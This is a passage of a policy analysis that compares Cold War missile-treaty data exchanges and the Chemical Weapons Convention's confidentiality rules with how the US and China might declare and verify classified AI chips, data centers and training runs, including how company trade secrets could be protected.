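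Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to a Reuters dispatch in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations. Trump had wanted nuclear arms control to be a central topic, according to ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026), but the leaders did not commit to reducing their arsenals. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

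The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries. But he said meetings of the three leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). A promise to talk about nuclear risks could eventually lead back to some exchange of data, but nothing reported from Shenzhen suggests that the leaders discussed such an exchange.

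### Whether the old data must stay secret

Both governments still have each other's files. The last full Russian declaration in American hands gives data as of September 2022, and Russia has an American one from the same date. Under Article VII, neither could publish the other's detailed data without consent. The article does not specify whether this duty continues after the treaty expires, and no public statement by either government seems to settle the question.

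General treaty law offers an argument for each answer. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties no longer have to perform a treaty once it expires. If keeping Russian data secret was only part of performing New START, the United States may now publish the data. But the convention also preserves legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. Russia could argue that it handed over the data on condition of secrecy and that the condition still applies. A lawyer could defend the first argument, but the second seems closer to what the negotiators wanted, since a promise of secrecy protects little if the other party may publish the data on a date known in advance.

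The suspension had already raised a similar problem. Russia claimed to have suspended the entire treaty, apparently including its duty to protect American data. The United States insisted that the treaty was still in force, so it remained bound to protect Russian data even though Russia was sending no new data.

Neither government appears to have published the data it received from the other. Each could retaliate if the other did. Both also treated the data as secret under their own laws, which remained in force after the treaty expired in February 2026. These laws protect against leaks, but a government that wanted to embarrass the other could declassify its copy.

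The risk also depends on the type of data. A warhead count from 2022 gradually becomes useless, while a silo's coordinates stay accurate as long as the silo exists. If the duty of secrecy survived the treaty, it would be awkward to lift, because the treaty required the parties to agree on releases in a commission that no longer exists. The negotiators could have prevented this uncertainty with one sentence stating how long the duty would last after the treaty ended, as commercial confidentiality agreements commonly do.

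## Whether classified AI programs can be declared like missiles

An AI program has no silos or warheads, so two governments that wanted to declare their classified programs to each other would first have to agree on what to list. Researchers have proposed several kinds of entry:

- AI chips, the specialized processors that do the calculations
- data centers, the buildings that house, power and cool the chips
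- training runs, the long calculations that produce a new model
- finished models, with what they can do and what their owners use them for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements that aim to limit dangerous AI development. Seven include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on how owners use their compute. These declarations would give inspectors specific claims to check, as declarations did under the missile treaties.

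### A draft agreement with a chip register

One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is written as a treaty, with articles and a commentary. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work toward superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers such AI a threat to human survival.

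The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more than 16 units (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place or network would have to keep them in a declared facility. Each country would send a register of these chips to a new technical body.

| | New START | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
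| Full data | every six months | every 90 days |
| Main entries | missiles, launchers and bombers by type and location | chips by type and location, and how they are connected |
| Unique identifiers | every missile and bomber | serial numbers where available |
| Notice of a move | mostly within five days afterwards | at least 14 days beforehand, and subject to approval |
| Checks at declared sites | up to 18 inspections a year | continuous |
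| Checks at undeclared sites | none on the ground | up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |
| Regular public data | three totals | none |

The commentary cites START I's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams as a precedent for the register. The draft also counts a broken chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, much like START I's rule for emptied silos.

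The right to inspect undeclared sites is limited because these challenge inspections need the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

The draft's disclosure rules for training go much further than those of the missile treaties. It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use, and bans those above 10²⁴. Before any run above 10²², a country would have to show the technical body all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check the code itself but could not take data or storage devices away.

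This openness depends on the ban. Under the draft, large runs could use only techniques from a common approved list, and research into better ones would be illegal, so a country that complied would have few valuable methods to hide. Two rivals still trying to outdo each other would have more of them to hide, so Article IV of the draft is a poor guide to how they could declare a classified program and keep it going.

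### How the draft treats secrets

Article VII lets the technical body use different checks at different sites. At sites sensitive for national security, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring, under stricter security rules. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, some of which exceed the 16-unit limit without doing AI work. They add that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if countries saw it as unfair.

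The exception would apply at the sites where a government would be most likely to put a classified AI program. New START made a similar exception for shipyards, but satellites could generally track the submarines that went in and out. A satellite can observe a closed data center's building, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are calculating.

The draft's confidentiality rules protect the two leading countries' secrets more from other countries than from each other. Article X requires the technical body to guard commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Article XIII denies countries access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If read literally, the two articles conflict, because the technical body can demand copies of a model during training. A final text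 would have to settle which article prevails.

Article XIII also lets the technical body publish detailed information if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Either the United States or China could veto the decision, though a veto would be useless once the information was out. The veto makes the rule resemble New START's requirement of consent.

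Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical route to the full agreement, and an earlier stage on that route is closer to the missile treaties. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially disclose the purpose, capabilities, and hardware of each of their "high-consequence AI systems", along with the locations and capacities of their data centers. They would also give advance notice of major training runs and deployments. The disclosures would exclude model weights and algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large data centers and models they had.

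### Checking a declaration without exposing the program

Two other studies examine how inspectors could check such declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

Locating declared chips is the easiest task. With existing methods, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Confirming that the chips are not being used for a large training run is harder. One approach is to repeat part of the declared work in a data center that both countries trust not to leak it, which the study calls "a tall order". The last task is to test a rival's model. The tester must be sure that it has the real model, and neither side wants to expose its secrets. Existing chips may not be secure enough to protect those secrets from a government.

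Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. This helps with ordinary commercial data centers, but in a classified program more access also exposes more secret information. Access is therefore least suitable as a substitute in classified programs, even though governments need one most there.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat secrecy as a requirement from the start. By confidentiality they mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorized access, especially theft. They divide the problem into checking that declared uses of compute are what the owner claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Six largely independent methods, or "layers", could contribute:

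- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The three technical layers could in principle confirm a declaration without revealing the model to the other side. But according to the study, a state could probably circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress, and verification without adequate limits could itself leak secrets. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation but would probably be harder to use on a classified program, whose staff face prosecution for talking to foreigners. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered it an open question whether external devices could cover every kind of chip.

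### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published a position on declaring classified AI programs to the other. Their agreements so far concern talks, incidents and principles. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

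In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither quoted passage mentions declaring chips, data centers or models. The channel resembles a crisis hotline more than a data exchange, because it could help explain an accident but would not give either side a list of what the other has.

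CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still refers to artificial intelligence. The difference may be only stylistic, but a data exchange would need definitions that both governments accept.

After the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This promise about conduct would be very hard for a foreign inspector to check. The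 1991 declarations on nuclear cruise missiles at sea were similarly hard to check.

### Where the comparison with missiles holds

The missile exchanges worked because the items they covered were suitable for declaration. Chips and data centers share many of the properties that made those items suitable, but models and their uses share few of them.

| | Easy to count? | Can outsiders check it? | Do details help a rival? | Accurate for six months? |
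|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and launchers | yes | by satellite and inspection | little, if they are in silos | mostly |
| AI chips | yes | by inspection | somewhat | mostly |
| Large data centers | yes | by satellite and inspection | mainly as targets | mostly |
| Training runs | with agreed rules | with difficulty | yes, if code is included | no |
| Model weights and algorithms | no | hardly, without exposing them | greatly | no |
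| Military uses | no | hardly | often | no |

#### Counting

Chips are easy to count. To express the total in H100-equivalents, an analyst would multiply the number of chips of each type by their speed relative to an H100. Much like START I's attributed warheads, this measures the equipment's capacity rather than its actual use.

A treaty also has to define when one training run ends and another begins, because developers often train a model in stages and adjust it later. The draft counts later training separately and sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement.

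Models are even harder to declare. Identical missiles are still separate weapons that each cost a great deal to build, whereas copies of a model are the same file, and their number can change within minutes. Two versions of a model may differ only slightly, or a small amount of extra training may give one an important new ability. A rival would therefore learn very little from a declaration that a country has "12 advanced models".

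#### Checking

Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling and other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite detection reliable for sites above about ten megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s, but it may miss smaller ones.

Inspectors can count the chips at any site they are allowed to enter, so the main difficulty is finding sites that a government has not declared. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures the same study uses, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only at large facilities, so intelligence agencies can presumably do much better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, or possibly millions,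 have no known owner.

A gap of that size matters more for chips than for missiles. If a country at New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads failed to declare 1.5 percent of them, it would leave out about 23, too few to affect the nuclear balance. But 1.5 percent of the world's advanced AI chips is about 300,000, which could be enough for an entire secret program.

#### What a rival could do with the details

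A rival that learns a silo's coordinates knows where a missile is, but not how to make its engines, guidance system or warhead. To copy the missile, it would still need designs, factories and flight tests. The United States and the Soviet Union also already had advanced missiles when they began exchanging data. They could even share measurements from test flights without revealing how to build the missile.

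Model weights differ from missiles because they can be copied as a computer file, and whoever has a copy has the model. A thief would still need chips to run it, but would avoid the work and expense of training. Treaty inspectors have never faced this risk with missiles.

Algorithms can be even easier to pass on, because a few pages may be enough to explain one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2. Suppose one country has 700,000 chips and a secret advance of this size, and its rival has 100,000 chips and older methods. If the first country described its method in a declaration, the rival's 100,000 chips could do what previously took 720,000. The first country would still have seven times as many chips, but it would lose its lead in methods unless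 it found another advance.

Describing a system's military uses could also make it less useful to its owner, because a government that learned which of its networks a rival's system could break into would repair them. The early stage described by Scher and colleagues excludes weights and algorithms but covers the purpose and capabilities of important systems. Even an honest one-line description of a system meant for cyberattacks might reveal too much.

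Declaring a data center's location creates a different problem, because it can help an attacker. Large sites are visible anyway, but a register would show which buildings hold the most chips. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage, since gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but a government might disagree. The nuclear powers could declare their silos partly because they had submarines at sea that would survive an attack. A declared data center has no such backup unless its owner keeps chips and copies of its models elsewhere.

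#### How long a declaration stays true

Governments move missiles and build silos slowly, and New START's notifications covered most changes between the six-monthly data sets. Data centers also take time to build. Owners can move or add chips more quickly, but updates every 90 days and notice of transfers would keep a register reasonably accurate.

Activities change much faster. The draft agreement estimates that 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, and 1,000 could do it in about twelve days. A country could start and finish such a run between two declarations, so the draft requires reports beforehand. The owner can also switch chips from serving users to training a new model without moving any equipment, whereas loading extra warheads onto a missile requires a crew to open it.

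Even an accurate chip count becomes less informative over time, because research done elsewhere can make the same chips more useful, whereas it cannot add warheads to a missile. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after six months 100,000 chips could do training that would have needed about 173,000 at the start (100,000 × √3), with no change in the register.

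#### Whether the totals would compare

New START's totals were meaningful because both countries had the same limits and similar forces. AI holdings appear much less equal. Among the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company, Koopmanschap and Barten list 1.12 million as Chinese, which is under 6 percent of the world total. China may have more, including chips that appear under named companies. If the real gap is close to that large, Beijing might not want to confirm it, and Washington might see little reason to help China measure the American lead.

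Ownership also complicates national totals. An American company can own a data center in another country and rent its chips to a customer in a third. Under New START, each party declared its own government's weapons, but the parties to an AI agreement would have to decide which country declares those chips.

The most serious problem with declaring classified AI programs is that nearly everyone uses the same hardware. A missile launcher has one purpose, while the same chips can run a chatbot, design a drug or plan a military operation. Suppose a country declares a million chips, of which its army uses 30,000. If the army took over another 30,000 from commercial users, the national total would not change. A rival would need figures for each site to notice, and even those would not help if the army rented space in a commercial data center.

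### The case for following the missile treaties

Scher and colleagues believe that governments can track AI chips because they are expensive and specialized, and few companies can make them. In one way, chips should be easier to track than missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union built missiles in their own factories, so each had to watch the other's. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need, so much of the evidence about who has chips is in the records of companies that neither government owns.

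Baker and colleagues make the most hopeful argument about secrecy. They found a plausible way around every practical obstacle they identified, and they think each of their six verification layers, if fully developed, could confirm compliance on its own. If they are right, inspectors could one day check a claim about a training run without learning how the run worked, much as New START inspectors counted warheads under covers.

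The argument is convincing for chips and large data centers, although the records would not account for everything. China is developing its own chip industry, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. The argument is weaker for the programs themselves. A register might show 50,000 chips at a military site but not whether they are forecasting the weather or training a system to attack computer networks. Engineers still have to develop the AI equivalent of those warhead covers and persuade two hostile governments to trust it. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows a measure is possible but does not show it will work in a new field.

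### The case against

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports the best argument against relying on declarations, though they do not oppose AI agreements. They expect countries to be able to monitor declared chips and track new ones, but conclude that finding hidden chips will become intractable first, as dangerous training comes to require less hardware. At the threefold yearly improvement, a training project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 after two years, which could fit in a building that satellites might miss.

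*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that reviewing the training methods used on monitored chips can keep new algorithms off those chips but cannot prevent someone from developing and using them in a secret data center. A state could therefore declare every large facility accurately and still hide its most important work.

This objection is very strong against an agreement that must prevent even one dangerous training run, but weaker against an exchange that only aims to show each side roughly how much capacity the other has. START I and New START did not guarantee that anyone would find a secret missile base, but they made it risky to hide enough missiles to matter. An exchange could make hiding AI capacity similarly risky as long as the most capable programs need very large data centers. Monitoring new chips would also gradually make hidden chips scarcer as old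 ones wore out.

Such a register helps a government that worries a rival is secretly building several huge data centers, because its analysts can compare the list with satellite images, as they could with the New START database. It is almost no help in finding a small team with a much better algorithm, because the team could be working in a building that the rival has declared correctly.

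## Private AI developers' trade secrets in declarations between states

The building in that example would probably belong to a company. The United States government owned its Minuteman missiles and could decide alone what to tell Russia about them. Companies own most frontier AI models and most of the chips and data centers the models depend on. If Washington declared these to Beijing, it would give a rival government information that American companies keep secret from each other. China would face the same problem with companies such as Alibaba.

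Even a chip count can be commercially sensitive. A competitor that knows how many chips a developer has at one site can estimate how large a model the developer could train there. Training methods are worth far more because a competitor can use them directly.

American and Chinese AI developers compete for customers, unlike American and Soviet missile factories. If a Chinese official passed an American declaration to a Chinese developer, an American company could lose sales even if the US military lost nothing.

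### Soviet inspectors at American factories

Foreign inspectors have worked at private American weapons plants before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's plants. The American team went to Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet team went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987 and was still making other motors. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history, calls such monitoring of a private plant "extraordinary".

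The inspectors could not enter the plant. They patrolled a two-mile fence around it and watched the exits, which 400 to 500 vehicles used each week. The Americans had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II, originally defined as 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Those vehicles left by a special road, where the inspectors measured the cargo while American escorts watched. The inspectors could therefore learn the size of the largest motors Hercules shipped, but they had no right to see how the company made them.

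Employees and managers at Hercules received security training before the inspectors arrived. General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, said the escorts were there "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

At other plants, the Soviet teams went inside. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* describes three inspections of a General Dynamics complex in San Diego that had once made banned cruise missiles. The company got four hours' notice of each visit. Ten inspectors walked through the 1.6-million-square-foot plant with tape measures and scales, but could examine only objects of the sizes the treaty specified. If the company refused to open a shipping box, an American took two photographs of it with a Soviet camera for the inspection report. The Defense Department paid the company's costs.

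START I had similar rules. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* included several that protected a plant's owner:

- Representatives of the plant joined the official escorts, and inspectors could speak to the host country's personnel only through the escorts.
- The host could examine the inspectors' equipment and impound anything that could do more than the inspection required.
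- Only the host could take photographs, and only of objects or buildings about which a question had arisen.
- Inspectors could not reveal what they had learned, even after leaving the job, unless their own government agreed.

The last rule stopped an inspector from selling a company's secret to a competitor, but the inspector's government could lift the rule without the company's consent. The inspector could also tell that government everything they had learned.

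Russia never used its right to permanent monitoring under START I. According to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a Pentagon fact sheet, the monitored site would have been a Thiokol plant in Promontory, Utah, that assembled Peacekeeper missiles. The right lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States announced that production had stopped. Inspectors could still make shorter visits to private plants. FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States* lists the Magna plant and an Aerojet plant in Sacramento among the places where inspectors could look for secret assembly of mobile missiles.

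American companies had help preparing for foreign inspectors. *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996) describes a program that the Defense Department set up in 1990 to get defense facilities ready for inspection. Its members included the CIA, the FBI and the Commerce Department. A comparable program for AI companies would have to teach them which questions inspectors may ask and which screens to switch off.

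The monitoring at Magna lasted almost 13 years, until May 2001. It could protect Hercules's trade secrets because a rocket stage is large, so inspectors could ignore most of the traffic and did not need to enter the plant. A similar post outside a data center could check the flow of chips, but a chip fits in a briefcase, so inspectors would have to search nearly every vehicle. They could not detect the transfer of model weights, which travel over a network cable.

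Inspection equipment that records data raises more objections than a tape measure does. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray machine to tell banned missiles from permitted ones inside closed railcars. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to several details, including how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes. In March they let three missiles leave the plant unscanned, and the American secretary of state protested. Harahan reports that experts from both countries settled the dispute within weeks by changing the procedures. Companies would probably object in the same way to the monitoring devices that researchers have proposed for AI data centers, because these would handle information much more valuable than the outline of a missile.

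### How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats company secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent in one respect, because it covers thousands of commercial plants. Many chemicals that can be used in weapons are also used to make plastics, pesticides or medicines. Companies report on these chemicals to their own governments, which send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year.

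The Convention requires less detail about chemicals with large civilian markets. A plant declares its yearly production of these chemicals only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. An AI agreement could use ranges for chip counts, but wide ranges hide growth. A data center declared as having between 10,000 and 100,000 chips could grow from 12,000 to 90,000 without changing its declaration.

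The Convention's Confidentiality Annex limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. The declaring state decides how sensitive its information is, and the OPCW handles it under three classification levels, from "restricted" to "highly protected". Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Papers needed only to inspect one plant may be kept locked up there. The OPCW can publish general information about how the Convention is working, but to publish a state's confidential data it needs consent from the government rather than the company, as in New START.

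The Annex also requires the OPCW to routinely give member states one another's declarations, which they need to judge compliance. A Chinese official can therefore receive information about a private American chemical plant. Each government must keep such information confidential and use it only for the Convention's purposes. This arrangement is probably the closest existing model for declaring a private AI data center to a rival state.

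"Managed access" rules give companies further protection during inspections that one member demands at another's site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for the presence of listed chemicals. It must then make a reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid was harmless. These rules look well suited to AI laboratories, but no member demanded such an inspection in the Convention's first quarter century, so nobody knows how they would work in a real dispute between rivals.

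In routine inspections, the OPCW's portable instruments can run in a mode that reports only chemicals on the OPCW's list. An inspector can confirm that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning what it does contain. AI inspectors would benefit from a similar device that examines a training run and returns only yes or no. But the chemical instruments work this way because governments agreed on a list of molecules and chemists know how to recognize each one. No comparable list of dangerous training methods exists, and publishing one might teach people how to use them.

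#### Liability and American law

The Confidentiality Annex states that the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak a secret. Its director-general can punish them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission handles disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. A company that loses a trade secret cannot bring its own case before the commission and has to rely on its government.

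The United States therefore added its own protections in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act exempts companies' confidential business information from public records requests, with some exceptions, and makes it a crime for officials to disclose it improperly. It also lets companies sue the US government in American courts for losses that OPCW inspectors cause, so they don't have to pursue an international body.

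Other parts of the law weaken the inspections. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and samples taken in the United States may not go abroad for analysis. Other countries could claim the same exceptions. An AI law with a similar clause could let a government keep inspectors out of the data centers its rival most wanted to see.

The law also came late, and without it the government had trouble making companies report. The United States did not submit its main industry declarations until 2000, three years after the Convention took effect. A president who promised China data on privately owned chips would face the same difficulty unless Congress had first required companies to supply it.

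#### Known breaches

The best-known leaks from the OPCW concerned the war in Syria rather than industry. In 2019 internal documents appeared that questioned the organization's findings on an attack in Douma. An investigation concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Foreign intelligence services also threaten the organization's confidential data. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's computer network from a car parked nearby.

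No major leak of company secrets from the OPCW seems to be publicly known after more than 25 years. This is encouraging, though a company might never find out that its process had leaked. Chemical declarations are also less tempting to steal than AI declarations would be, because they list products and quantities, and a competitor would need much more than that to copy a process.

### What AI companies already tell governments

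AI companies already make some disclosures in two tiers, one public and one for regulators. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU law.

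| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | safety framework, report on each new model | safety framework, report on each new model | summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Regulator only | summaries of risks from internal use, every three months | summaries of risks from internal use, every three months | technical documentation on request; under the code, full safety documents |
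| Serious incidents | within 15 days | within 72 hours | without undue delay |

In California, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York's rule is much the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Neither treaty required a similar explanation. Readers of the New START totals had to know the treaty to work out what was missing, whereas they can at least see that something has been removed from a redacted safety framework.

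The private tier in California covers models that a company uses itself and has not released. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for these models public, but legislators changed this to confidential summaries. The state's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the public will get some information from a yearly report that combines incidents and removes names. Only a few companies are large enough for the strictest rules, so readers may often be able to guess which one had an incident.

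New York also exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened registration on 10 November. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, with ownership details if they are privately held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

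Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither American law has an obvious equivalent. Article 78 shows that a legislature can allow company secrets to be shared abroad, but the provision seems meant for friendly regulators.

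### Why a rival government is different

A company that trusts California with a risk summary has reasons not to trust China with it. It can sue a California agency or lobby the legislature to change the law, and officials who leak may face an American court. It has no such recourse against a foreign ministry. China, unlike California, is also trying to build competing models.

American law would not automatically allow the transfer either. SB 53 lets state officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it names no foreign recipients. Even then, officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. Sharing between American states is still being worked out. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as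 a secure channel.

The existing reports also contain the wrong information for a missile-style exchange. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and protect their model weights, but not to list their chips by building or give notice before a large training run. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU law excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company could comply with all three laws and its government would still lack most of the information it would need for a declaration to a rival, particularly about classified work.

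#### The dispute over distillation

Mistrust between the United States and China over company secrets grew in 2026, when the US government accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do it with their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing products.

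Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Many developers do use it, but that does not answer the complaint that the companies broke the terms under which they got access. In a data exchange, a promise not to misuse a rival's information offers little protection if the two governments disagree about whether a practice is theft or normal engineering.

The dispute is less relevant to the danger of declaring chips, because nobody can distill a model from a list of data centers. Testing a rival's model is riskier, because a tester who sends it a million questions could use the answers to help train another model. An agreement that allowed such tests would have to limit the number of questions and control who kept the answers.

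### Possible protections

The simplest protection is for the home government to collect data from its companies and declare only a total. This works poorly when there are few companies. Suppose the United States declared that four companies had 10 million chips between them. If analysts had already estimated three of them at 3.5 million, 2.5 million and 2 million, they could subtract to get 2 million for the fourth, much as Kristensen worked out the number of warheads on American submarines. A total is also hard to check, because inspectors count the chips in individual buildings and would need to know which buildings the total includes.

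Washington could instead ask for each company's consent before declaring anything about it. Some might agree in return for a benefit. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, the United States might replace sweeping export bans with narrower rules, and chip companies could earn more. But chip companies would get most of that benefit, while the developers who use the chips would give up most of the secrets. A company with something to hide could also refuse, and each refusal would leave a gap in the declaration. If the government made consent a condition of public contracts, fewer companies would refuse, but their consent would be much less voluntary.

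Consent means even less where companies cannot easily resist the state. A 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support the country's intelligence work, so China could probably hand over its companies' data more easily than the United States could. American companies would also worry that Chinese officials would pass their secrets to Chinese competitors.

Compensation has a firmer basis in American law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Monsanto had given a federal agency test data on its pesticides. It had a claim for data submitted while the law guaranteed secrecy, but not for data submitted after the law gave notice that the agency might disclose it. Congress could therefore reduce the cost of future claims by telling AI companies in advance what the United States would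 share with other governments, though this would protect taxpayers more than the companies.

Money is also a poor remedy for a lost method, because even a generous payment would leave a competitor with the method. To be compensated, the company would have to prove that the competitor got the idea from the declaration, rather than finding it independently or reading it in a published paper, and then show what its lead had been worth.

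Finally, the two governments could limit how each used the other's data, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They could allow only named officials to see it, bar those officials from working for AI companies for several years, and keep the most sensitive papers at the owner's site. These rules would make careless leaks less likely, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted to help its own industry, because it could use an idea without copying the document. If a Chinese laboratory adopted an American method six months after a declaration, investigators would struggle to tell whether the laboratory had obtained the method through espionage or developed it independently.

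These protections would therefore work best for information that is of little use to a competitor. Governments could probably persuade companies to let them declare a large data center whose location and approximate size are already known. They would have a much harder time with training code, even if they promised secrecy and offered to pay.

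## Dividing AI declarations between confidential and public tiers

An AI treaty would have to sort such information field by field, as START I did when it put its notifications into four classes. The illustrative scheme below assumes two rival states that declare every site with more than 10,000 AI chips, update the figures every six months and notify each other of large training runs between updates.

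| Field | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National chip total | Public, to the nearest 500,000; exact figure after three years | Shows the overall trend without giving away individual sites |
| Site list | Confidential | Inspectors need addresses, but a complete list would help an attacker choose targets |
| Chips per site | Confidential | Inspectors can count them, but competitors could estimate a developer's plans from them |
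| Owner | Delayed release: company names after one year, without sites or quantities | The press already reports on many large sites, and citizens should know which companies the treaty covers |
| Large training runs | Delayed release: confidential notice beforehand, public count for the year one year later | Advance notice makes checks possible, and an old count reveals little about current work |
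| Safety test results | Public summary when the owner releases the model, otherwise confidential | Users need to know the risks, but full results could help people misuse the model |
| Military use | No declaration | A rival could hardly check the answer, and could use an honest one to prepare its defenses |
| Weights | No declaration | Whoever copies them has the model |

Most of the confidential tier covers what each state has. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than information about how owners use their chips, because declarations of use would contain the models and methods themselves. They still propose that states declare weights, data and code, using technology that lets a rival test them without reading them. The scheme here leaves out weights because that technology is not yet secure enough.

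Military chips still count toward the national total and appear in the site list. A rival would therefore learn how much computing capacity an army has at its own sites, but not what the army does with it.

### How a public total can give away a site

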